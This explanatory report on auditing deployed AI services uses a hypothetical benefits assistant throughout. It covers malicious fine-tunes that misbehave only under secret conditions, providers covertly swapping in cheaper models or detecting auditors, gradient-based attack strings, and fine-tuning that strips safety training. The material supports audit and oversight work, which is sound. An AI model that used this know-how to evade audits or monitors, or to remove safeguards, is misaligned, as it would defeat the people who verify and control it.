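A changed model can also look normal when asked ordinary questions. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune models on examples the customers supply, as the contractor for the benefits assistant might do. A malicious customer can remove a model's safeguards this way, using training examples that each look harmless, and the resulting model may misbehave only under conditions that the customer knows.

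Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to catch such models before deployment. Their auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools to read the training examples, question the model from before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones, auditing each 20 times with every combination of tools.

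| What the auditing agent could use | Malicious fine-tunes detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training examples | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Random alarms would detect 1% at this false-alarm rate, so questioning the models alone was almost useless. An outsider who audits a fine-tuned service only through its answers is in a similar position, but usually lacks the original model for comparison.

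Giving the agent more tools did not always help. When no false alarms were allowed, it detected only 6.2% of the malicious fine-tunes with the full set of tools. It detected 45.3% with a smaller set that included the training examples, questions to the models and a benchmark it could adapt to the suspected attack. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to real damage, because benign fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

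The 1% figure is uncertain. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%, and all 100 audits were of the same five benign models. Even if the rate is exactly 1%, most alarms could be false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 fine-tunes are malicious. The agent would catch about 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 19 would be right. The agent could still be a useful filter before human review, but if certification relied on it alone, nearly half of the malicious fine-tunes would be certified.

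### Testing at the point of delivery

Auditors should judge a service by what reaches the user after every wrapper and decoder has run. For the benefits assistant, this means grading the text on a claimant's phone and the voice on the telephone line, at the settings the office uses. The auditor should also record whether a safeguard or fallback fired during each test. When the testing company Andon Labs ran Fable 5 through Vending-Bench, no request fell back to Opus 4.8, so the results describe the underlying model and Anthropic could report them that way.

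Tests of the bare model are still worth doing because they show how bad the outcome could be if a safeguard failed. Anthropic runs some tests on Mythos 5 and others on Fable 5, and states which model each result describes. Quoting a result for one as if it applied to the other is misleading.

Testing at the point of delivery multiplies the work. If the benefits office offers an app, a website and a telephone line in five languages, there are 15 versions of the service. Showing that a version stays within a 1% ceiling takes 299 clean answers, so all 15 take 4,485. The auditor can test less where versions share components, but she needs the operator's records to know that they do.

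The rule is also hard to follow when several companies build one service. Anthropic can test its model and its own apps, but it doesn't see how a contractor's software trims an answer to fit a phone screen. The contractor sees what appears on the screen, but not what the developer's classifiers or steering vectors did to the answer before the contractor received it. Only someone who tests the service as a claimant would use it sees the combined effect, and she may have no right to find out which company caused it.

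The rule also doesn't help much against a wrapper that detects the auditor, affects very few users or changes the day after the audit. Finally, an error in the output doesn't show what caused it. If the telephone line gives the wrong date and the app gives the right one, the auditor can blame the speech software. If both are wrong, the fault might lie in the weights, the system prompt or an outdated rulebook, and asking the assistant more questions may not settle which.

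## Testing whether the live service matches the audited model

An auditor who certified the benefits assistant in March and comes back in June needs to know whether it is still the same service, which is claim 3 of the certificate. The assistant can word its advice differently each time, so she can't simply check that it repeats its old answers. What should stay the same is the probability of each answer:

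P_live(y | x) = P_audited(y | x)

for every question x that claimants ask and every possible answer y. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, define an honest provider in the same way, with the advertised model in place of the audited one. The auditor never sees these probabilities, only samples of answers. A two-sample test measures how different two samples are and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

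### A test on ten answers

Suppose the auditor saved five answers to the question "Do I have to tell you about a new job?" in March and collects five more in June. For simplicity, she looks only at the first word of each.

- March: Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes, You
- June: Yes, You, You, You, You

She then works through four steps:

1. She compares each answer with the others from the same month. Six of the ten pairs match in March and six in June, so the average similarity is 0.6 in both.
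2. She compares each March answer with each June answer. Eight of the 25 pairs match, or 0.32.
3. She calculates 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.56. If the two months were alike, this figure would be close to zero.
4. She puts all ten answers in one pile and deals them into two groups of five in every possible way. Of the 252 ways, 52 give a figure of 0.56 or more.

The p-value is 52/252, or 21%, so she has no good evidence of a change. With ten answers from each month, split eight to two in March and two to eight in June, the p-value would be 2.3%, below the usual 5% threshold.

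*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to language models. Its measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the calculation in step 3 averaged over many prompts. Two long answers are almost never identical, so the measure counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. Hundreds of answers can be divided in too many ways to list, but a computer can shuffle them at random a thousand times instead.

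### A changed service can still comply

Every answer in that example could be correct. "Yes, you must report it" and "You must report it" give a claimant the same advice, but a two-sample test would still detect the difference with a large enough sample. The test checks whether the live service matches the audited model, not whether it stays within the certificate's limit on serious errors. If the contractor moved the assistant to a better model, it could fail the test while making fewer errors. An unchanged assistant could also exceed the limit if a new benefit rate made its answers wrong.

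On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services' answers explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Some pairs of services gave answers that were far apart even though both solved almost none of the problems, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

An auditor could run the same test on grades instead of wording, treating two answers as similar if both are right or both are wrong. That would be closer to what the certificate covers, but it needs a grader and can miss real changes in the model. It would be more practical to run the wording test first, since it needs no grader, and have the caseworkers grade a new sample if it shows a change.

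### Llama services in 2024

Gao and colleagues first measured their test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. They altered five models with publicly downloadable weights by lowering the numerical precision or adding a watermark. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test usually detected a short round of fine-tuning, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It easily detected a complete swap between unrelated models.

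They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, through which nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers than the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

That result doesn't mean that 11 endpoints were running the wrong model. Lower precision, a watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting could also explain it, and only two of the companies disclosed changes of this kind. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares the connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

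The choice of prompts affected the outcome. Amazon's Llama-3 8B passed on Wikipedia passages and programming problems but failed on ordinary chat instructions. An auditor of the benefits assistant should therefore test it with questions about benefits.

### Mixing in a cheaper model

A provider that wants to save money without getting caught can send only some requests to a cheaper model. This hurts the two-sample test more than one might expect. If a share r of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected discrepancy is

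r² × (the discrepancy for a complete swap)

because the average features of the answers move by a fraction r and the measure squares that movement. At 20% substitution, only 4% of the original signal is left. At 10%, it is 1%.

Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version of it. Once the share of 8-bit answers fell to 20%, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from their 8-bit versions.

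The other methods they tried on text alone did no better:

- *Classifiers.* In earlier work, a program trained to recognise a model's style told different models apart about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained such programs to separate full-precision models from 8-bit ones, and accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%.
- *Asking the model.* Models often know their family name but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt can also instruct a model to give a false name.
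- *Benchmarks.* One Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A provider that hides its temperature setting can blame a larger gap on that.

A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found token probabilities more informative than text, but many services don't return them. Even a service that does could return the genuine model's probabilities only when it suspects an audit.

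### When honest providers differ

Two honest companies can run the same weights and still produce measurably different text. They may choose different temperatures, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting these choices. Hardware and software also affect the output. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 questions to several services, the answers never exactly matched those from the same model run on their own machines. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference will therefore accuse some honest providers.

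An auditor can compare the live service with several reference versions of the audited model. Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This keeps false alarms rare, since an honest provider matches at least one reference. But each version the auditor accepts also gives a dishonest provider another way to pass.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to tolerate all the ordinary variation at once. They defined 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each experiment and recalibrated two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, to rarely flag any of those configurations. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, both tests had zero power. The Gao test used only two answers per prompt in that comparison, but a separate check with ten also detected nothing, even at 25% substitution.

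Their own method starts from the observation that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that look odd. It requires the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs each answer through the model and calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is its expected value under the model, and σₜ² is its variance. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own text typically is. The auditor then finds the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which cancels most shared shifts, and counts the answers that still score above 3.

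In one experiment, the threshold was seven odd-looking answers in 200. A provider that substitutes 10% of its answers supplies about 20 from the wrong model, so the auditor catches it only if roughly eight of those 20 look odd.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial endpoints. On 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To simulate cheating, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated from the claimed one. At 10% substitution and 200 requests, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models they audited:

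| Model providing 10% of the answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

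A lack of data does not explain the zero in the last row, since the power was still only 7% with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. This old model was much easier to detect when it came from the outside provider, so detection evidently depended on its serving settings as well as its weights.

Which endpoints the test flags depends heavily on the list of accepted configurations. When Mei and colleagues left the settings that penalise repetition off the list, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose from at most 3.5% to 26.9%. The test also flagged an endpoint that added a documented system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Yet three Qwen endpoints that ran the model at 4-bit precision almost always passed.

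For a certificate, this much tolerance has a drawback as well as a benefit. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 could make the benefits assistant wrong more often, but a method that adjusts for temperature would probably adjust for that change and miss it. It would be better for the provider to declare its settings at the audit. The auditor could then test against those settings alone, which would make the test more powerful and let it cover changes in settings that affect the advice.

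### Preparing the test before deployment

An auditor with access to the certified system can also prepare in advance. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) does this for image generators. Unlike more tolerant approaches, it counts any undeclared change to the model or its settings as a violation.

The auditor first collects 100,000 images from the certified generator. She trains a network on small patches of these images, with a first layer that suppresses the subject of the picture and keeps the faint traces generators leave in the pixels. She also trains the network to reject slightly altered patches, so that it learns the boundary of what to accept. To test a new image, she uses the network to score every patch and averages the scores of the most suspicious ones. She sets the threshold using a separate set of 10,000 images from the certified generator, usually so that 1% of its images fail.

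At that setting, one image was enough to detect about 99% of swaps between unrelated generators and 93% of swaps between versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. The hardest version swap to detect was from 1.4 to 1.5, at 86%. Shortcuts within the same model were harder still. When Yao and Juarez halved the number of steps that Stable Diffusion 2.1 took to refine a picture, they detected the change in 81% of the images. They didn't test any commercial service.

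A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a service that produces millions of images. At a rate of 0.1%, single-image detection of Stable Diffusion version swaps fell to 62%, but averaging over five images brought it back to 98%. All five need to come from the same generator, and a provider could weaken the average by mixing in images from the audited model.

The method assumes that enrolment is honest. If a provider used its best generator for the certification tests and a cheap one for the 100,000 enrolment images, the auditor would train her network to accept the cheap one, and every later check would show no change. Even with honest enrolment, the auditor can't tell from this method whether a provider changed its service to save money or to fix a fault.

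For text, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a hidden mark in the reasoning summary, the short account of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. The auditor picks a secret set of words for each model and trains an adapter that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts those words in the summaries the service returns. A summary from another model should contain too few of the claimed model's words.

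With a 1% false-alarm rate, this method detected between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The main experiments used small models, with at most seven billion parameters. Translating the summaries into another language and back, or similar bilingual rewriting, replaces the marked words and so lowers the detection rate. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 79% and a worst case of 57% after such rewriting. When they trained a substitute to imitate marked summaries, the auditor accepted up to 63% of its forgeries.

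The method's main weakness is that a provider could have the certified model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, and the mark would still be genuine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test authenticates only the summary. The provider also has to run the auditor's adapter, so an outsider can't use the method without the provider's cooperation.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

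A service can also drift from the audited model by accident. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
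- Misconfigured servers corrupted some of the output of three models, for between four days and about a week.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares code for a particular chip, disturbed how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected tokens for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and says it has strict equivalence standards for them. Bugs affected different models on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, one of the bugs, a routing error, began on August 5, but its effect did not grow until August 29.

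Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss earlier errors. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company identified the problem only after numerous complaints. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more continuous checks.

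An identity test compares the text itself, so it can still detect a mistake when the answer recovers later. But even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, a two-sample test would have had about 2.6% of the signal of a complete swap. The counting method from Mei and colleagues could have picked out answers with odd characters, but probably not answers that were just slightly worse. Only Anthropic could have run the counting method, since outsiders don't have Claude's weights.

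The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 show that an audit's findings can depend on whether the auditor tests through the API or the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that none of the three changes behind the faults affected the API, so a comparison through the API would have missed them. One was a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. An auditor who sent single questions in fresh sessions would have missed it even in Claude Code. Anthropic's own reviewers and automated tests also missed it.

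### References, disguise and repetition

All these tests need something trustworthy to compare the live service with. The auditor can download the weights of an open-weight model, or use the developer's official API for a closed model sold through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three unofficial resellers against official APIs and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave different distributions of answers from the official versions. It also cautions that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the samples it compares.

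The auditor of the benefits assistant has neither option, because the certified service includes the contractor's prompts, filters and rulebook. Her reference has to be the answers she saved in March, with the exact questions, settings and route she used. She should leave out questions whose correct answers have changed since then. If the provider recognised her in both March and June, the two samples may match even though claimants get different answers from the ones she sees.

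Some tests make the auditor easy to recognise. The two-sample test, for example, typically needs about ten answers to each question, and few claimants ask the same question ten times. The auditor can spread the repeats over many accounts or, if she has the model's weights, use a method like that of Mei and colleagues, which needs only one answer per question.

She also has to repeat the test, since a service that matches in June may not match in July. But if she tests an unchanged service every week at the 5% level, she has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Setting the level at 0.1% reduces that to about 5%, but makes her miss more real changes. She could instead collect a fresh sample after an alarm, and accuse the provider only if the difference appears again.

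Even a careful auditor will probably miss some substitutions. If the provider used the previous release of the same model for 5% of requests, an auditor who sent 200 requests and used the method from Mei and colleagues would detect it less than a fifth of the time. A modest cut in precision may be just as hard to detect. The auditor can also miss a complete swap if it affects only people the auditor doesn't imitate, such as claimants who write in Polish.

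## Inspecting the deployment pipeline

If the benefits assistant sends questions in Polish to a cheaper model, the rule for this may be one line in a configuration file. An inspector who can open the file can read the rule, but an auditor who can only send questions has to think of asking in Polish, then collect enough answers to notice the difference. The inspector still needs output tests to find out how often the cheaper model is wrong, but she will know to run them in Polish.

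### What the inspector examines

For the benefits assistant, she would ask the contractor for these records:

| Record | What she can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Source code and build records | What the software does with a request, and which version of the code is running |
| Routing rules | Which claimants get which model, and when |
| System prompts and rulebook editions | What instructions and documents the model received |
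| Filter thresholds | How suspicious an answer must look before the filter blocks or edits it |
| Adapters and decoding settings | Whether the contractor has altered the model or the way it picks words |
| Release approvals | Who allowed a change, and after which tests |
| Change logs | What has changed since the audit |
| Stored requests and answers | What claimants asked and received |

She would also talk to staff, because practice can differ from the paperwork. A release checklist might require a test in Polish that the engineers skip when they are in a hurry.

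An inspector can still examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies run many versions at once, including previews for partners and models tuned for particular customers, so an inspector may examine the best-behaved one. She may also examine a staging configuration, which engineers use to try out changes, without checking that it matches the live service. She should therefore begin with a list of everything the contractor runs.

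### Tracing one answer

Suppose a claimant asked in Polish on June 9 whether she had to report a job she worked twelve hours a week, and the assistant told her she didn't. She kept a screenshot, and the inspector takes it to the contractor's office.

1. *Find the entry.* The inspector looks up the conversation in the log and compares the stored answer with the screenshot. If they differ, either the app changed the answer after the log recorded it or someone has edited the log.
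2. *List the versions.* The entry should give the version of every component that handled the request, from the system prompt to the output filter, along with the decoding settings.
3. *Read the rules in force.* In the routing table for June 9, she finds a rule, added on June 2, that sends Polish to a smaller model. The auditor tested only the main model in March.
4. *Find the approval.* An engineer added the rule to cut costs. A manager approved it after a test of 200 questions, all in English.
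5. *Check the program.* She has the contractor rebuild the software from the archived source code, then compares the result with the program that ran on June 9. This works only if the build process produces an identical file each time.
6. *Rerun the question.* Since the wording can vary, she runs the question 100 times with the June 9 configuration and 100 times with only the routing rule removed. If the advice is wrong 40 times with the rule and never without it, she has found the cause.

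The assistant may still be within its 1% ceiling because few claimants write in Polish, but those claimants now get a worse service than the one the auditor tested.

One successful trace doesn't prove that the records are good in general. If the inspector draws 59 logged answers at random and can reconstruct the configuration behind all of them, she can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 95% of the log.

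The contractor's records also take her only as far as the developer's API. The contractor rents its model, so its log might contain only the model's name. To learn about the developer's own classifiers, routing and numerical precision, she needs access to the developer's records too.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an inspection can establish depends on how much the company lets the auditor see and how much she has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the leading AI companies:

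| Level | What the auditor gets | What she could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | API access to several versions for weeks or a few months, with the option of switching safety classifiers off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Already in January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the systems' internals; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Problems in areas she didn't sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed systems | Early to mid-2026 |
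| 3, high | Full access to all models over several years; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that no designer had foreseen | Possibly late 2027 |

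The dates for the top three levels depended on new investment. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and higher levels would cost several million dollars a year.

Only level 4 aims to rule out serious deliberate deception. Level 3 should expose most concealment, but it isn't enough when the stakes are very high and the reader thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat. Tracing the Polish answer was roughly level 2 work, because the inspector saw logs and spoke to staff but assumed the contractor was not actively deceiving her. Her inspection should cost far less than $1 million, since a benefits assistant is much smaller than a leading AI company.

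A certificate at any level would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment pathway. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be suspended or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it. Deciding which changes are material is hard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus. The size of an edit is a poor guide, since a single instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, contributed to worse code. For the benefits assistant, the certificate could lapse after any change of model or routing, while a prompt edit would trigger a short repeat test.

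### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Even an inspector who can read all the code may miss manipulation that happened before the provider chose a model. Models with nearly the same accuracy often disagree about individual people, and *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a developer can exploit this. In "soft manipulation", the developer trains many plausible models and keeps one that gives the decision it wants. In "hard manipulation", it trains one model and then edits its parameters.

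| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and sample outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus her own queries | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The above, plus a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An edited model fails the third test because rerunning the training code produces the unedited version. A cherry-picked model passes because it comes from the disclosed code and data. To detect cherry-picking, the auditor would need to know about the models the developer threw away. If the developer has to register its search plan before training, the auditor can check that the chosen model came from that search.

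It can be fairly easy to edit a model to change one person's result. Suppose the benefits office's other model, which decides whether to pay a claim at once or hold it for a check, uses two decision trees. Each tree sorts a claimant into one of two "leaves", and the claimant's score is the sum of the numbers stored in their two leaves. The first tree has leaves a and b, and the second has c and d. Anna lands in a and c, Ben in a and d, and Carla in b and c. If someone adds 0.5 to a and c and subtracts 0.5 from b and d, Anna's score rises by 1 while Ben's and Carla's stay the same.

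A fourth claimant in b and d would lose a full point, so the edit can't be hidden from all four in this tiny model. Chou and colleagues prove that if a model has enough adjustable numbers relative to the number of distinct people, an edit can move one person's score to any value the model can produce without changing the scores of the others. The exception is anyone the model cannot distinguish from the target, whose score changes with hers. In four standard datasets on credit, income and reoffending, they could reverse the decision for everyone in the validation sample except one person, while the usual measure of prediction error stayed within 1% of the reference model's.

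Cherry-picking was less powerful but still worked on many people. Chou and colleagues trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset. For 4.6% of people in the income data and 48.5% in a small German credit dataset, at least one model within 1% of the reference model's error reversed the decision. Adding further checks on accuracy and fairness lowered these figures to 3.4% and 35%.

The method also works on totals. The reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change, but equally accurate alternatives gave figures from −11% to 48%. A company defending itself against a damages claim could choose the model that best supported its case.

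Chou and colleagues tried the method on conventional prediction models, not language models. A cherry-picked model can meet a certified error rate and still harm particular people. For example, if a claimant appealed against a hold on her payment, the office could search for an equally accurate model that also held her claim. Chou and colleagues suggest keeping dated versions of deployed systems so that a tribunal can examine the model that made the decision. They also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, grouped by setting, such as insurance, hiring and credit scoring. In every setting, the rules called for some documentation but didn't require developers to register a plan in advance.

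### How governments validate encryption

Companies may object that an inspection would expose their trade secrets, but makers of encryption products have accepted inspections of this kind for years. The US government requires the encryption products it buys to use validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. This gives vendors a strong reason to submit their modules for inspection.

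The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* sets out the procedure. The vendor chooses an accredited private laboratory, which reviews the documentation and source code and tests the module. The laboratory sends its report to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which run the programme jointly. The two bodies question the laboratory and, if satisfied, issue a certificate. The source code stays confidential, but a public register lists the exact version validated and includes a security policy that leaves out proprietary details. Anyone, including a competitor, can later file a technical objection.

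Validation is slow. In a talk for a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) said a typical validation at the lowest security level takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the government's list before it reached the final stage in June 2026, 301 of them in the first waiting stage. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 182 modules.

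The programme issued interim certificates to reduce the queue. atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024) explains that these last only two years and rest on a less rigorous review. A longer-term plan is for laboratories to submit test evidence in a standard format that software can process. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a trial system.

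After an update, the old version keeps its certificate, but the new one has none until a laboratory has tested it, even if the update fixes a known security hole. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) strongly recommends installing the fix anyway and then seeking an expedited validation. A benefits office would face the same problem when a benefit rate changes, and it might be tempted to leave the wrong figures in place if correcting the rulebook suspended the certificate.

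The year-long wait would be impractical for AI services, whose models can change within weeks. Encryption is also easier to judge than advice, since a laboratory can check most encryption functions against a known correct output, while two caseworkers may disagree about whether a piece of advice is right. But the programme shows that an outsider can read secret code and publish a useful result, as long as the certificate specifies one exact version.

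### When the provider controls the evidence

The contractor could show the inspector one set of code and run another. Researchers could check Volkswagen's engine code against independent copies, but users of an online service don't have a copy of its code. The inspector can choose a live server herself and compare the program on it with the one she reviewed, though she will probably need the contractor's staff to give her access. Hardware that signs a statement of what software it has loaded would make her less dependent on them.

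Logs have a similar weakness because the contractor writes them. An independent company could receive a copy of each entry as it is made, or the log could be tamper-evident. In one common design, each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so a later edit creates a mismatch. Neither method prevents the contractor from recording something false or leaving out a conversation. To check for that, the inspector needs answers collected by claimants. If 2% of all conversations were missing from the log, 149 randomly collected answers would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one missing conversation.

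An operator can also change a routing rule minutes before an inspection and change it back afterwards. Unannounced visits make this harder, but each visit shows the live settings at only one moment. If the assistant used a cheaper model for two hours a day, an inspector who checked them at a random time would have a one in twelve chance of seeing it. Twelve such visits would raise that to 65%. Continuous monitoring of the configuration is much better, provided the contractor can't route requests around the monitor.

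An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on her findings may still have an interest in a good result because she wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and AI companies, and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields typically limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which may be unrealistic with so few leading AI companies to audit. For level 3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

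In the encryption programme, vendors choose their own laboratories. A laboratory can't test a module that it helped to design or has a stake in, and it faces penalties for submitting one that doesn't conform. The main protection is that government reviewers check every report. But the wait for those reviewers is the main cause of the delay, so a similar scheme for AI would need far more reviewers or much better automation.

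Employees may know about a hidden rule that no inspector would find. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, at level 4, rewards for reporting computing power that a company has not accounted for. These measures should work better at a large developer than at a contractor with two engineers, where everyone would know who had made the report.

Penalties for false statements can help too, but only if the statements are specific. Chou and colleagues assume that the risk of punishment deters developers from inventing results, but a developer could describe an edited model as "post-processing" and a cherry-picked one as the product of a "model search" without clearly lying. The inspector should ask the contractor to sign a statement she could later disprove, such as "no component has selected a model by language or account since March 1". If the contractor refuses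 without good reason to sign or to show her the routing table, she should count that against it.

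## Access to the model's weights

An inspector who has every configuration file for the benefits assistant can understand its routing rules by reading them, but not the model's weights, which are billions of unlabeled numbers. To learn from the weights, she has to run the model and measure or alter what happens inside it.

People have disputed for years whether auditors need access to a model's weights. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated and argue for much deeper access.

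Google had a point about source code, because the code that runs a language model mostly describes how to multiply and add, and nobody could tell from it whether the benefits advice is any good. But Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the weights as well, along with "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that there are too many possible inputs to test, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw. They are right that queries can reveal failures but cannot rule out the worst cases. However, auditors can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on how often failures occur, which is all they need to check a 1% ceiling on serious errors.

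### What an auditor can do with the weights

The simplest benefit of having the weights is that an auditor can repeat a run exactly. If she fixes the decoding settings, the hardware and software, and the random numbers that pick each token, the same question should give the same answer, and she can change one thing at a time. She can also read the probability of each token. Suppose that once in 1,000 attempts, the assistant tells a claimant she "needn't" report a job. An auditor who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs only one, provided she knows which word to look for. Some services return token probabilities to ordinary customers, so reading them doesn't always require the weights.

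Reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, does take inside access. To look for a concept in them, the auditor can compare claimants who mention a disability with otherwise identical claimants who don't:

v = mean(h | disability) − mean(h | no disability)

Here h is the list of activations at some point in the model, and v is a direction in the space of such lists. A "probe" scores new text by how far its activations point along v. The auditor can also change the activations while the model is running,

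h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength, and see whether the advice changes. The probe tests whether the model registers the disability, and the subtraction tests whether that affects the answer.

Casper and colleagues suggest a similar check for whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence against pandering than even-handed answers would be. In practice, an auditor can show only that the classifiers she tried failed.

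The weights also speed up the search for failures. Suppose the auditor wants 20 tokens that, added to a claimant's question, make the assistant give wrong advice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change just one of the 20, and without the weights she has to try them one by one. With the weights, she can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each input number would affect the result, and use it to estimate all two million at once:

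L(new token) ≈ L(old token) + (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

L is the logarithm of the probability of the wrong advice, e_old and e_new are the lists of numbers that represent the old and new tokens inside the model, and ∇L is the gradient at that position. The estimates are rough, so she runs the model on the most promising few hundred changes, keeps the best and repeats.

Such searches often end in strings that look like gibberish, which human testers would rarely think of. Claimants wouldn't type them either, so these failures matter more for services that people attack deliberately. Outsiders can sometimes use the method too. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running the search on an openly available model and trying the result on the closed ones.

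Fine-tuning can show whether safety training has removed an ability or only hidden it. Researchers have undone almost all of a language model's safety measures by training it on a small number of harmful examples. A model that refuses every dangerous request in an output audit could therefore still be dangerous if someone stole its weights or the developer sold fine-tuning access.

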